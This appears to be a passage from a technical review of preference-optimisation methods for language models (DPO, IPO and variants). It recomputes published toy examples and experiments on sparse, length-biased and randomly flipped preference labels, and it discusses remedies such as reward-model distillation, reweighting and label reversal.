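Some answers appear only once or twice in the data, so their coverage is partial. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) analyse this case as a form of reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on the learned reward but badly on the true one. They consider prompts with three possible answers whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and they restrict the policy's scores to the same range, so no answer can be more than $e$ times as likely as another. This rules out infinite rewards, so their result does not depend on the argument about unanimous preferences.

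In Rashidinejad and Tian's first scenario, the reference policy is uniform, and the data include a good answer often and a poor one rarely. If the two answers' rewards differ by 1, annotators prefer the poor answer 27 per cent of the time, so its only label may favour it by chance. The paper proves that in some cases, with a probability of at least $1/(e(1+e))$, or about 10 per cent, this leaves the trained policy's expected reward more than 0.15 below that of the best policy allowed. The result holds for DPO and IPO at every $\beta$, and also for SimPO, a variant with no reference policy.

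In the bound, $1/(1+e)$ is the 27 per cent chance of a wrong label, and $1/e$ is roughly the chance that a comparison expected once in a dataset appears exactly once. The result covers datasets of any size, so the poor answer presumably becomes rarer as the dataset grows. If its frequency stayed fixed, later correct labels would outnumber the wrong one.

A KL penalty does little to prevent the loss of reward here. With a uniform reference and scores in this range, every allowed policy has a KL divergence from the reference of at most about 0.12 nats, so the penalty is always small.

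In their second scenario, the reference is already the best policy allowed, and the data contain few comparisons involving its best answer. If a stray label goes against that answer, training makes the policy worse. With the same 10 per cent probability, the loss of expected reward exceeds 0.1. This result holds for DPO at every $\beta$, even with an added term that raises the probability of chosen answers, and for IPO when $\beta$ is at most 1. Hu and colleagues also prove that training can damage a good reference, even when the preferences are known exactly.

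Without the limit on scores, the damage can be much larger. Suppose the reference gives a good answer 90 per cent of the time and a poor one 10 per cent, and the only label favours the poor one. At $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 1 moves the gap by 10 nats and lowers the good answer's probability from 90 per cent to 0.04 per cent. A shift of that size easily reverses a sound preference in the reference, which may be a gap of only 2 or 3 nats, but a gap of −20 nats caused by length stays negative.

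Sampling the pairs from the reference reduces this risk, because answers that the reference gives often then appear often in the data. Rashidinejad and Tian note that an earlier guarantee for χPO, a variant that penalises leaving the reference more strongly, depends on such sampling. Many pipelines instead reuse datasets of answers from other models. For those datasets, Rashidinejad and Tian recommend distrusting high estimated rewards for answers with little data (pessimism) and adjusting labels during training so that unreliable pairs have less influence.

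### Repeated rounds

Many developers train in several rounds. The current model writes new answers, annotators compare them, and the trained policy may then serve as the reference for the next round. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* analyses this loop for IPO using two settings between 0 and 1. The weight $\alpha$ is the influence of the current policy on the next reference, with the remainder going to a fixed base reference. The share $\lambda$ is the proportion of newly compared answers that come from the current policy. In the notation used here, the gap between two answers changes as follows:

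$$\delta_{t+1} = \alpha\,\delta_t + (1-\alpha)\,\delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{\Delta w_t}{\beta}.$$

Here $\Delta w_t$ is the difference between the two answers' chances of beating an answer drawn from the current mix. With $\alpha = 0$, this is the earlier identity with win rates in place of rewards. With $\alpha = 1$, each round builds on the result of the previous one, and the corrections add up.

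For DPO with ample labels that fit the Bradley-Terry model, each round adds $\Delta r/\beta$ to the log-probability gap between two answers. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reward difference of 1, a gap of −20 becomes −10 after one round, 0 after two and +10 after three. Updating the reference between rounds therefore corrects an inherited gap, and $T$ rounds have the same optimum as one round at $\beta/T$. Biases build up in the same way. The 60 per cent preference for longer answers multiplies their odds by 58 in one round and by about 190,000 in three.

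The repair also requires data that contain the better answer. At a gap of −20, the policy is 485 million times as likely to write the worse answer as the better one. If all the new pairs come from the policy, annotators will almost certainly never see the better answer, so developers must add answers from another source.

Repeated rounds also remove IPO's protection against unbounded rewards. When one of two answers always wins, $\Delta w_t$ is 1/2 whatever the mix. With a uniform reference, $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, each round adds 0.5 to the gap. After ten rounds the preferred answer has a probability of 0.993, the same as after a single round at $\beta = 0.1$, and further rounds raise it more. If the reference is only partly updated and $\Delta w$ stays constant, the gap settles at $\delta_{\text{ref}} + \Delta w/(\beta(1-\alpha))$. At $\alpha = 0.9$ the shift from $\delta_{\text{ref}}$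 is ten times as large as in a single round.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves a general result for preferences that follow a consistent ranking of answers and are stronger between answers further apart in that ranking. With $\alpha = 1$, the policy eventually becomes less diverse with every round and converges to giving only the top-ranked answer. With $\alpha < 1$, the paper finds that the policy gets closer to this extreme as $\lambda/(\beta(1-\alpha))$ grows, and argues that a more diverse base reference cannot prevent this.

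That last argument is too strong, because the settled gap contains $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ in full. With two answers, a unanimous preference, $\alpha = 0$, $\lambda = 1/2$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the paper's bound gives the better answer a probability above 0.99. But if the base gap is −100, the correction of 50 only raises the policy's gap to −50, where the policy almost never gives the better answer. The bound appears to need a base reference that is not too heavily skewed against the top answer.

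Preferences that run in a circle lead to a different failure. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability $1/2 + a$, and that the reference is uniform. Giving each answer a probability of one third is then a stable outcome only if small departures from it die out. The paper proves that they instead grow into lasting oscillations when

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1.$$

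If each answer wins 70 per cent of the time, so that $a = 0.2$, and all new data come from the policy, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the second term alone is 1.33, and the policy cycles between the three answers even when the reference never changes. If only half of the data come from the policy, the term drops to 0.33, and the balance is stable for $\alpha$ below about 0.82. At $\beta = 0.5$ with all data from the policy, it is stable for $\alpha$ up to about 0.97. The paper also proves a more conservative condition for any set of preferences, which guarantees convergence to a single policy when $\alpha$ and $\lambda/\beta$ are small enough.

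The paper also reports a test of the IPO update on preference tables built from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored answers on several qualities. Each table covers four answers to one prompt. For each pair of answers, the researchers picked one quality at random and converted the difference in scores into a preference probability. This produced 4,924 tables with a consistent ranking of the kind described above and 118 with cycles. Larger values of $\alpha$ or $\lambda/\beta$ concentrated the policy almost entirely on one answer in the first group and caused stronger oscillations in the second. Cycles were rare even though mixing qualities at random makes them more likely than using a single criterion would. This suggests that loss of diversity is the more common danger, although the researchers trained no language models in this test.

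These calculations use exact preference probabilities for every pair of answers. A real pipeline draws a finite number of samples, so an answer that has become rare enough drops out of the new data, and later rounds have no labels that could restore it.

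## Small examples that can be computed exactly

When a prompt has only three or four possible answers, the optimum of each loss is easy to calculate and compare with the result of training. Azar and colleagues used problems of this size to compare DPO with IPO. Recalculation confirms most of their results, but two do not follow from the data as printed. A separate three-answer example shows that DPO can make a policy worse even with unlimited, unbiased labels.

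### Three answers in strict order

Azar and colleagues trained a policy with one adjustable score per answer on a single prompt with three answers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The dataset has one label per pair: $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$, and $a$ beats $c$. They trained it for 18,000 steps of Adam with a learning rate of 0.01 and nine randomly drawn labels per step. They report that DPO converged to a policy that gives only $a$, whatever the value of $\beta$, while IPO stayed closer to the reference when $\beta$ was large. The results were almost the same across ten random seeds.

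The DPO result matches the unanimity proof's prediction, since $a$ never loses. The simulation also shows that an ordinary optimiser can reach this result in a modest number of steps. But a run of fixed length will always fall short if $\beta$ is large enough. Adam would give different figures, but under the earlier gradient-flow formula, 18,000 steps at the same learning rate on one unanimous pair would raise the winner's probability from 50 per cent to 99.7 per cent at $\beta = 1$, and only to 74 per cent at $\beta = 10$.

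IPO's optimum is a least-squares problem. Each of the three margins has a target of 1/2, so the implicit rewards minimise

$$\big(\hat r_a - \hat r_b - \tfrac12\big)^2 + \big(\hat r_b - \hat r_c - \tfrac12\big)^2 + \big(\hat r_a - \hat r_c - \tfrac12\big)^2.$$

As in the earlier example with the same pattern of labels, the best compromise gives the first answer a reward 2/3 higher than the last. If we fix the sum of the rewards at zero, they are 1/3, 0 and −1/3. With a uniform reference, these rewards give the following policies.

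| $\beta$ | IPO: $a$ | IPO: $b$ | IPO: $c$ | DPO's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 | always $a$ |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.23 | always $a$ |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.001 | always $a$ |

This agrees with Azar and colleagues' account of both methods. But the contrast depends on the labels forming an order. If the three labels were coin flips, they would form a cycle in a quarter of datasets, and both methods would then leave a uniform reference unchanged.

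### An answer without labels

The next simulation concerns an answer that is never preferred to another. Azar and colleagues argue that DPO sets its probability to zero at any $\beta$, and that such answers are much more common in real data than answers preferred to all others. The dataset printed in their paper has two labels, $a$ over $b$ and $b$ over $a$, so the answer $c$ is never observed. They report that DPO again ignored the reference, whereas IPO lowered the probability of $c$ gradually as $\beta$ changed.

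Neither loss can produce this effect from those two labels. When each answer has its own adjustable score, training never changes the score of an answer without labels. The labels for $a$ and $b$ also balance, so the optimal margin is 0 under both methods. The policy should therefore stay at the reference for every $\beta$, apart from some jitter in the first two scores caused by the random batches.

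Adding a label for $b$ over $c$ to the dataset would produce the pattern that the text describes. DPO would then send the probability of $c$ to zero at every $\beta$. IPO would fit rewards of 0, 0 and −1/2, so with a uniform reference $c$ would keep a probability of 0.32 at $\beta = 10$, 0.23 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.003 at $\beta = 0.1$. The printed dataset may therefore lack a label. Azar and colleagues' November 2023 preprint has the same two labels and the same claim, so comparing the versions does not show whether a label is missing, and the researchers did not release their code with the paper. The argument about answers that never win holds either way, because it follows from Ford's condition.

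### Four answers and a disputed winner

Unlike the preprint, the proceedings version of the paper includes an example with four answers and known preference probabilities. Each row below gives the chance that one answer beats each of the others, with 0.5 for a comparison with itself.

| | vs 1 | vs 2 | vs 3 | vs 4 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
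| Answer 2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.51 |
| Answer 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| Answer 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 2.75 |

Preferences among the first three answers form a cycle, and answer 4 beats each of them 75 per cent of the time. According to Azar and colleagues, at $\beta = 0.1$ IPO picks answer 4 and DPO picks answer 1, because answer 1 beats answer 2 99 per cent of the time, which skews DPO's rewards.

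If annotators compare all pairs equally often, this cannot be DPO's optimum. Each answer's predicted win rates must add up to the same total as its recorded ones, so the rewards rank the answers by their row sums, and answer 4 comes first with 2.75 against 1.99 for answer 1. Solving the equations numerically gives rewards of 0.83 for answer 4, −0.02 for answer 1, −0.28 for answer 3 and −0.54 for answer 2. With a uniform reference and $\beta = 0.1$, a policy trained with DPO would give answer 4 more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and one trained with IPO would give it 78 per cent of the time.

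The general formula for ΨPO gives the same winner, answer 4. It averages the logits of the preference probabilities, which greatly exaggerates the 99 per cent win, but the logits still sum to 3 × 1.10 = 3.30 for answer 4 and 4.60 − 1.10 − 1.10 = 2.40 for answer 1.

Uneven sampling could explain the published result. If the comparison between answers 1 and 2 appeared more than about 22 times as often as each of the others, DPO's optimum would put answer 1 first, while IPO would still prefer answer 4. But the paper does not mention such an imbalance, and an imbalance would not explain the further claim that DPO fails to stay near the reference as $\beta$ grows. All the optimal rewards are finite here, and with balanced sampling at $\beta = 10$, DPO would give answer 4 a probability of 0.27, close to the uniform 0.25. The discrepancy could also come from incomplete training or an error in the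 printed table.

### A thousand equally good answers

An appendix to the proceedings version has a larger test, in which the labels contain no information. There are 1,000 answers, annotators are indifferent between all of them, and the dataset consists of 1,000 random comparisons. The ideal policy is the uniform reference. DPO moved far from it at every $\beta$ tested. IPO also failed at small $\beta$, but it came close to the reference as $\beta$ increased.

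The reason is that each answer appears only about twice. If we treat the number of appearances as a Poisson variable with mean 2, about 23 per cent of the answers appear and always win, another 23 per cent appear and always lose, and 14 per cent never appear. DPO's optimal rewards are therefore infinite for hundreds of answers that are no better or worse than the rest. With coin-flip labels, the winning and losing groups have the same expected size, although Azar and colleagues describe a few winners and many losers.

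In another test with 100 answers, both methods approached the reference as the number of labels rose from 100 to 1,000, and IPO needed far fewer labels than DPO. DPO recovers because fewer answers have only wins or only losses as labels are added. By the same calculation, the expected number of such answers is nearly half the total with 100 labels, about one with 500, and below 0.01 with 1,000.

The small experiments by Azar and colleagues are too limited to support their claim to have proved IPO better suited to sampled preferences. The reference in this test was already ideal, which favours a method that stays close to it. If the reference were poor and the labels good, staying close to it would be a disadvantage. Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to future work.

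### When the policy class is too small

These simulations give each answer its own score. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* examines policies that cannot adjust each answer separately. DPO then finds the nearest implicit reward that the policy can express, as mentioned earlier. If $r^*$ is the true reward and $n_{ij}$ labels compare answers $i$ and $j$, the nearest reward $\hat r$ minimises

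$$\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\; \mathrm{KL}\Big(\sigma(r^*_i - r^*_j)\,\Big\|\,\sigma(\hat r_i - \hat r_j)\Big),$$

where each term compares the true chance of preferring $i$ to $j$ with the chance the policy implies. If the policy can express $r^*$, every term can be zero and the counts do not matter. Otherwise the counts decide which preferences the policy gets wrong.

The paper's example has three answers, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference policy has $\theta = 0$, so all three answers are equally likely and the average reward is 1. Answer 1 is more likely than answer 3 only when $\theta$ is positive, and answer 2 only when $\theta$ is negative, so no value of $\theta$ can make both more likely than answer 3, although both have higher true rewards.

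Writing $u = \beta\theta$, the implicit margins are $2u$ for answer 1 over answer 2, $u$ for 1 over 3 and $-u$ for 2 over 3. The true differences are −1, 1 and 2. Comparisons between answers 1 and 3 therefore pull $\theta$ up, and the other two kinds pull it down. The derivative of the loss is zero when

$$2n_{12}\big[\sigma(2u) - \sigma(-1)\big] + n_{13}\big[\sigma(u) - \sigma(1)\big] + n_{23}\big[\sigma(u) - \sigma(-2)\big] = 0.$$

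With 5 comparisons of answers 1 and 2, 5 of answers 2 and 3, and 50 of answers 1 and 3, the solution is $u \approx 0.40$. With 10 comparisons of each pair, it is $u \approx -0.43$. In both cases the labels split in exactly the true proportions.

| Comparisons | $\beta$ | Answer 1 (reward 1) | Answer 2 (reward 2) | Answer 3 (reward 0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | – | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
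| Mostly 1 against 3 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| Balanced | 1 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| Mostly 1 against 3 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.97 |

The values at $\beta = 1$ match the paper's published results. With the unbalanced data, training makes the best answer less likely than the worst one and lowers the average reward. Setting $u = 0$ shows that, if the other two pairs are equally common, the policy moves the wrong way once comparisons of answers 1 and 3 are more than about 3.6 times as common as either of them. Changing $\beta$ cannot correct the direction, because the solution for $u$ does not depend on it. At $\beta = 0.1$, the pair counts alone determine whether the policy almost always or almost never gives the best answer. IPO also moves the policy the wrong way, but only a quarter as far.

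RLHF with the true reward does not have this problem. At $\beta = 1$, its optimum for the same one-parameter policy is about $\theta = -1$, with an average reward of 1.42. If the reward model is accurate and training finds the optimum, the average reward cannot fall below the reference's. The reference is an available policy with zero penalty, so the optimum's average reward minus its penalty must be at least the reference's average reward.

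Balanced data do not guarantee an improvement either, because the effect of a given set of comparisons also depends on the reference. Suppose the reference has $\theta = 2$, which gives answers 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.87, 0.02 and 0.12. Balanced comparisons again lower $\theta$ by 0.43 at $\beta = 1$, which nominally favours answer 2. But most of the probability that answer 1 loses goes to answer 3, and the average reward falls from 0.90 to 0.87. RLHF would instead raise $\theta$ slightly. In a talk on the same example, *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan (2025) warned that developers in general cannot predict whether the outcome will be good or bad.

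### Adding free offsets

The proposed repair, AuxDPO, adds a trainable offset to the implicit reward of each answer. The offsets can account for preferences that the policy cannot express, so those preferences no longer distort its parameters. Without a restriction, the offsets could explain every label and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore requires that

$$\sum_i \pi_{\text{ref}}(i)\,\delta_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(i) = 0,$$

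where $\delta_i$ is the offset of answer $i$ (not a log-probability gap). Under this condition, adding the offsets to the true rewards would not change the direction of a small RLHF step away from the reference.

In the one-parameter example with a uniform reference, the condition reduces to $\delta_1 = \delta_2$. The offsets can then account for any lead of answers 1 and 2 over answer 3, but not for a difference between answers 1 and 2. $\theta$ depends only on that difference, through $2\beta\theta = -1$. At $\beta = 1$, both datasets give $\theta = -0.5$ and an average reward of 1.20, as the paper reports.

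This moves in the right direction but covers only half the distance to RLHF's optimum of about −1. The proof that AuxDPO recovers the RLHF solution relies on an approximation that is accurate when $\beta$ is large and the policy stays near the reference. At $\beta = 10$ the two solutions nearly agree, at −0.050 and −0.053.

The paper also tests AuxDPO on language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B was trained with each method on UltraFeedback, a large set of preference comparisons, and then tested on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The original model got 25.4 per cent of the questions right, the DPO version 27.1 per cent and the AuxDPO version 39.3 per cent. DPO lowered accuracy in some subjects, including law, where it fell from 27.3 to 23.6 per cent. AuxDPO needed much more memory than DPO, with about 81 gibibytes reserved on most of the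 processors, compared with 26 for DPO.

These gains do not prove that misspecification was the cause. The restriction on the offsets supplies one equation per trainable parameter, but there are only two offsets per training pair. In the small example, one equation still lets the three offsets vary. With 8 billion trainable parameters and a few hundred thousand pairs, the equations force every offset to zero unless the gradients happen to be linearly dependent, and with zero offsets AuxDPO is the same as ordinary DPO. The implementation for large models avoids this by imposing the restriction as a penalty on each batch and keeping the offsets away from zero. The offsets may therefore help for another reason, such as absorbing part of a margin that the network would otherwise have to fit. However, the paper reports a clear advantage for AuxDPO when only a small part of the network is trainable,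 as its theory predicts.

### From three answers to a language model

The one-parameter policy is a counterexample to the claim that DPO always improves on its reference when correct labels are ample and optimisation is perfect. DPO fails there because frequent comparisons override rare ones that the policy cannot satisfy at the same time. Azar and colleagues' simulations show that overfitting can appear in ordinary training runs. Neither example shows how often these failures occur in large models, because the researchers chose the answers, the rewards and the policy class to make the failure visible.

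Whether the misspecification results apply to language models is especially uncertain. No network can express every possible reward over all texts, so every language model is misspecified in that sense. But if a large network can fit every pair in its dataset, which Fisch and colleagues think is usual, it no longer has to compromise between those pairs according to their counts. Conflicts could still arise among similar prompts, in networks with few trainable parameters, or on texts outside the dataset.

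## Experiments with biased and wrong labels

A language model trained on thousands of comparisons can lower its loss by learning any feature that helps predict the preferred response. Fisch and colleagues measured this effect on real text, using summary length as the feature. More recent experiments mostly flip labels at random instead. Remedies for random flips rely on most of the labels being right, so they do not help when the labels share a bias.

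### Summaries selected by length

In an experiment first published in 2024, Fisch and colleagues used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries that people have compared. They trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it as an oracle to relabel every pair and later to score the finished policies. After relabelling, the longer summary won in 61 per cent of pairs (a summary counted as longer if it had at least 10 per cent more tokens). They then drew seven training sets of 30,000 pairs each, in which the longer summary won 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 or 80 per cent of the time.

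None of these labels is wrong by the oracle's standard; the bias comes from the choice of pairs. To reach 20 per cent, the researchers needed about 6,000 pairs in which the longer summary won and 24,000 in which the shorter one did. If the oracle always picked the summary it scored higher, a policy that ranked summaries exactly as the oracle does would fit all seven sets. But length is easier to learn than quality. For a policy that relied on length alone, the most skewed set would have the same 80 to 20 split as the Pell Grant example, which at $\beta = 0.1$ is enough to multiply the shorter summary's odds by about a million.

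The policies started from PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model, after supervised fine-tuning on human-written summaries. Each trained for 10,000 steps with 16 pairs per step, a little over five passes through the data. Fisch and colleagues chose checkpoints and settings using a validation set, trying values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100 for the DPO variants.

They compared DPO and IPO with four variants of their own. Distilled DPO first trains an explicit reward model on the same biased pairs, then trains the policy to match its scores. Pessimistic DPO adds the KL penalty described earlier, which discourages the policy from abandoning answers that the reference model gives. The third variant combines the two, and the fourth replaces the single reward model with an ensemble of five.

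### Results at each level of bias

Fisch and colleagues report that preference training gave sizeable improvements over the supervised model at every level of bias. They plot the rewards but do not tabulate them, so their statistical tests are the strongest evidence on how the methods differ.

When the labels favoured the longer summary in half of the pairs or fewer, every method that used distillation beat both DPO and IPO (p < 0.01), and the ensemble generally did best. When they favoured it in 70 or 80 per cent, distillation from a single reward model did best and again significantly beat both. Fisch and colleagues claim no significant advantage at 60 per cent, the level closest to the 61 per cent in the full data. Pessimistic DPO without distillation did not improve on the distilled methods.

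The harder cases were those in which shorter summaries usually won. One reason is that the oracle is biased towards longer summaries, because it was trained on the judgements of people who preferred them. A policy that learns to write longer summaries from the 80 per cent set is therefore exaggerating a bias the oracle already has. Another reason is that the 20 per cent set is about twice as far from the full data in log-odds (1.83) as the 80 per cent set (0.94).

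The best $\beta$ was lower when longer summaries won more often. This fits the theory, in which a small $\beta$ magnifies whatever preference the labels contain. Magnifying that preference helps if the judge shares it; otherwise it is better to stay near the reference. But a developer can tune $\beta$ this way only with an unbiased validation signal. If the oracle also scored the validation summaries, every method in the experiment benefited from a signal that real projects often lack, and an untuned DPO run could do worse.

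The confidence intervals account for variation from sampling test examples, but not for variation between training runs. In pilot studies, Fisch and colleagues found that changing the random seed had little effect on the results, but they did not check this for every method and setting because of the cost.

### Reward model distillation as a remedy

With $r$ for the explicit reward model and $m(y_1, y_2)$ for the policy's reward margin between two answers, the distillation loss is

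$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - m(y_1,y_2)\big)^2\Big].$$

The distillation stage needs no labelled answers, so developers could use far more pairs than annotators have compared. The reward model can also be larger than the policy. In the TL;DR experiment, though, the reward model and the policy were trained on the same pairs, so distillation had no extra data.

It is not obvious why distillation should help, since the reward model learned from the same skewed pairs. One possible reason is that a trained reward model gives graded targets, with small margins for close pairs and large ones for clear pairs. IPO's target is also finite, so finiteness cannot be the whole explanation, but it is the same for every pair. If $r$ gives 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser, the distillation loss becomes IPO's, up to the scale of $\beta$. Fisch and colleagues also cite earlier findings that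 explicit reward models generalise better than DPO's implicit ones. Their experiment does not separate these explanations.

The experiment does not show whether RLHF is more robust than DPO, because all the policies learned from a fixed set of answers and none used reinforcement learning. It shows that an explicit reward model can improve the use of biased data, but a policy that generates its own answers could also find text that the reward model scores wrongly.

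Training one reward model for 3,000 steps adds only about 15 per cent to the chip time of a policy run. Five would add about 75 per cent if each trained for as long. Training used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a policy and 16 for a reward model, both at roughly 0.1 steps per second. Scoring the training answers takes little time by comparison, because developers can do it once in advance.

The gains were small on data without an artificial length bias. Fisch and colleagues compared distillation with DPO on Anthropic's Helpfulness dataset, using Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge. Distillation from an ensemble won 49.7 per cent of comparisons and lost 46.9 per cent, with the rest tied. Distillation from one reward model won 48.2 per cent and lost the same share.

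### An ensemble that counteracts a known bias

Each of the ensemble's five reward models learned from a different subset of the training data. The longer summary won in 20, 40, 50, 60 or 80 per cent of pairs, depending on the subset. On each training batch, the policy matched the reward model closest to its current implicit rewards, while a penalty kept it near the reference model.

Fisch and colleagues tracked which reward model in the ensemble fitted best. Policies trained on data that favoured short summaries mostly matched reward models trained on data that favoured long ones, and vice versa. The ensemble therefore counteracted the bias in the data in both directions. This helps when the judge has the opposite preference, but it should lower reward when the judge shares the bias, which may be why the single reward model did better at 70 and 80 per cent.

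Developers can build the subsets only if they know in advance which feature is misleading. An ensemble of different checkpoints of one reward model doesn't require this knowledge, but it brought no gain. The subsets can also be small. If the longer summary wins in 6,000 of 30,000 pairs, a subset in which it wins 80 per cent of the time can contain at most 7,500 pairs.

Developers who know about a length bias have simpler options than the ensemble, such as balancing the data or adding the bias to the margin during training, as described earlier. Fisch and colleagues did not compare the ensemble with either of these.

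### Random flips with the same method as opponent

To study random noise, researchers swap the chosen and rejected answers with a fixed probability. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) swapped the answers in 20, 30 and 40 per cent of pairs in TL;DR and in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for one pass over the data, training only a small set of added parameters.

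GPT-5.1 compared each method's answers to 800 prompts with those of plain DPO. Many comparisons were ties, so win rates alone are misleading. The table shows wins minus losses in percentage points, calculated from the published scores. A positive figure means the method beat plain DPO.

| Method | TL;DR, 20% flipped | 30% | 40% | HH, 20% flipped | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | −42 | −29 | −13 | −34 | −23 | −11 |
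| Conservative DPO | −22 | −24 | −15 | −21 | −21 | −9 |
| Robust DPO | +33 | +41 | +41 | +25 | +33 | +22 |
| Dr. DPO | +44 | +52 | +37 | +40 | +44 | +24 |
| PACMR-DPO | +48 | +53 | +50 | +45 | +61 | +24 |

Dr. DPO is a distributionally robust variant of DPO, and PACMR-DPO is Qu and colleagues' method. With 800 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 2.5 points, not counting variation between training runs. PACMR-DPO's small leads over Dr. DPO at 20 per cent are therefore uncertain, but its 17-point lead on HH at 30 per cent is hard to explain by the choice of prompts.

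The two methods with finite targets on single labels, IPO and conservative DPO, did worse than plain DPO throughout. Both are designed to restrain DPO, but after one pass the policies may have been more likely to learn too little than too much. Conservative DPO shrinks margins that noise has already reduced, while robust DPO enlarges them. IPO's target of 1/2 is also low. A smaller $\beta$ might have let these policies move further, so the results do not show that finite targets always fail under noise.

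*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) found the same weakness in conservative DPO, which did worse than plain DPO in 18 of 21 comparisons on UltraFeedback without added label flips. The comparisons covered three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and seven sets of prompts.

### How reweighting helps

PACMR-DPO uses a small network to assign each pair a weight. The network takes the policy's implicit rewards for both answers as input, but has no information about which labels are wrong. Qu and colleagues train it with a consistency test, in which they translate each prompt from English into Chinese and back, and the policy should still prefer the same answer. Only pairs on which the policy is fairly confident count towards this test.

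With 20 per cent of labels flipped on TL;DR, the average weight was 0.72 for correct labels and 0.33 for flipped ones. With 40 per cent flipped on HH, the weights were almost equal, at 0.52 and 0.50. The method still beat plain DPO by 24 points in that HH experiment, the same margin as Dr. DPO and close to robust DPO's 22. Most of that advantage must have come from something other than identifying wrong labels.

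Qu and colleagues also tried a much simpler rule, a fixed weight of $\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the current margin in favour of the labelled winner. It did nearly as well in several cases, beating DPO by 44, 53 and 37 points (wins minus losses) on TL;DR, and by 45, 49 and 20 on HH.

Weighting each pair's loss by $\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin, can work because it cancels the extra weight that ordinary DPO gives to wrong labels. If training treats $\sigma(m)$ as a constant, the total weight becomes $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$, which is about 0.045 both for a correct label at a margin of 3 and for a flipped one at −3. This method doesn't require identifying the wrong labels, but it also reduces the weight of correct labels on hard pairs.

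Qu and colleagues also trained the weighting network on a small set of clean preference labels instead of the consistency test. This did no better overall. On TL;DR, with 20 per cent of labels flipped, the clean labels gave a win rate of 53 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for PACMR-DPO. With 40 per cent flipped, they were slightly ahead, at 63 per cent to 61. The researchers suggest that the clean set may have been too small to represent the full range of preferences. Clean labels also matter less when flips are random, because most of the noisy labels are still correct.

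The choice of confidence threshold may have favoured PACMR-DPO. With 20 per cent of the labels flipped on TL;DR, raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.70 lowered its lead over DPO from 48 points to 34. The published scores at 0.60 are identical to the headline results, so the researchers appear to have chosen the threshold using the same comparisons that produced those results.

### Reversing suspicious labels

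PLC-DPO sometimes trains on the opposite of the label. It compares a pair's current margin with a running average over recent batches. It mostly follows the label when the margin is well above average and mostly reverses it when the margin is well below. Near the average, it also discourages a large margin in either direction. Training starts as ordinary DPO, and the corrections begin after a warm-up.

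Cho and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 5 to 30 per cent of labels flipped. The next table gives win rates on the Vicuna prompts against a DPO model trained on the original labels. An open reward model judged the responses.

| Method | 5% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 49 | 47 | 35 | 27 |
| Dr. DPO | 51 | 46 | 43 | 34 |
| γ-PO | 52 | 49 | 44 | 31 |
| RE-PO | 47 | 48 | 41 | 39 |
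| ROPO | 56 | 55 | 65 | 57 |
| PLC-DPO | 67 | 66 | 71 | 62 |

Four of the six methods, all designed to improve on plain DPO, fell well below the clean baseline when 30 per cent of the labels were flipped. But the table has no row for plain DPO trained on flipped labels, so it does not show how much of the damage these methods prevented. Cho and colleagues credit rDPO to a paper by Park and colleagues, not to Chowdhury and colleagues. If that citation is right, rDPO is a different method from the robust DPO in the previous table, and its collapse here does not contradict robust DPO's success there.

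The Vicuna set has only 80 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of 5 to 6 points, and each method had a single run. PLC-DPO and ROPO both scored higher with 20 per cent of labels flipped than with 10 per cent, ROPO by 10 points, although the extra noise is unlikely to have improved either policy.

Win rates also depended on the judge. Without added flips, the larger Qwen2.5-7B policy trained with PLC-DPO beat its DPO counterpart on 77 per cent of Vicuna prompts when the reward model was the judge, and on 61 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was. ROPO's win rate fell from 72 to 55 per cent with the same change of judge.

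Reversal seems to be important to the method. On four sets of prompts without added flips, the full version had an average win rate of 59.0 per cent against DPO. The average was 51.6 per cent without reversal and 57.6 per cent without the term for near-average pairs. A version that only reduced the weight of uncertain pairs averaged 53.4 per cent.

Cho and colleagues also replaced some pairs with ones whose answers had equal quality scores, which makes the preference label arbitrary. As the share of such pairs rose from 0 to 30 per cent, PLC-DPO's win rate over DPO trained on the same data rose from 58.3 to 68.5 per cent. At a 30 per cent share, the win rate of RE-PO, a rival method, was 51.6 per cent.

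### Smaller losses and weaker preferences

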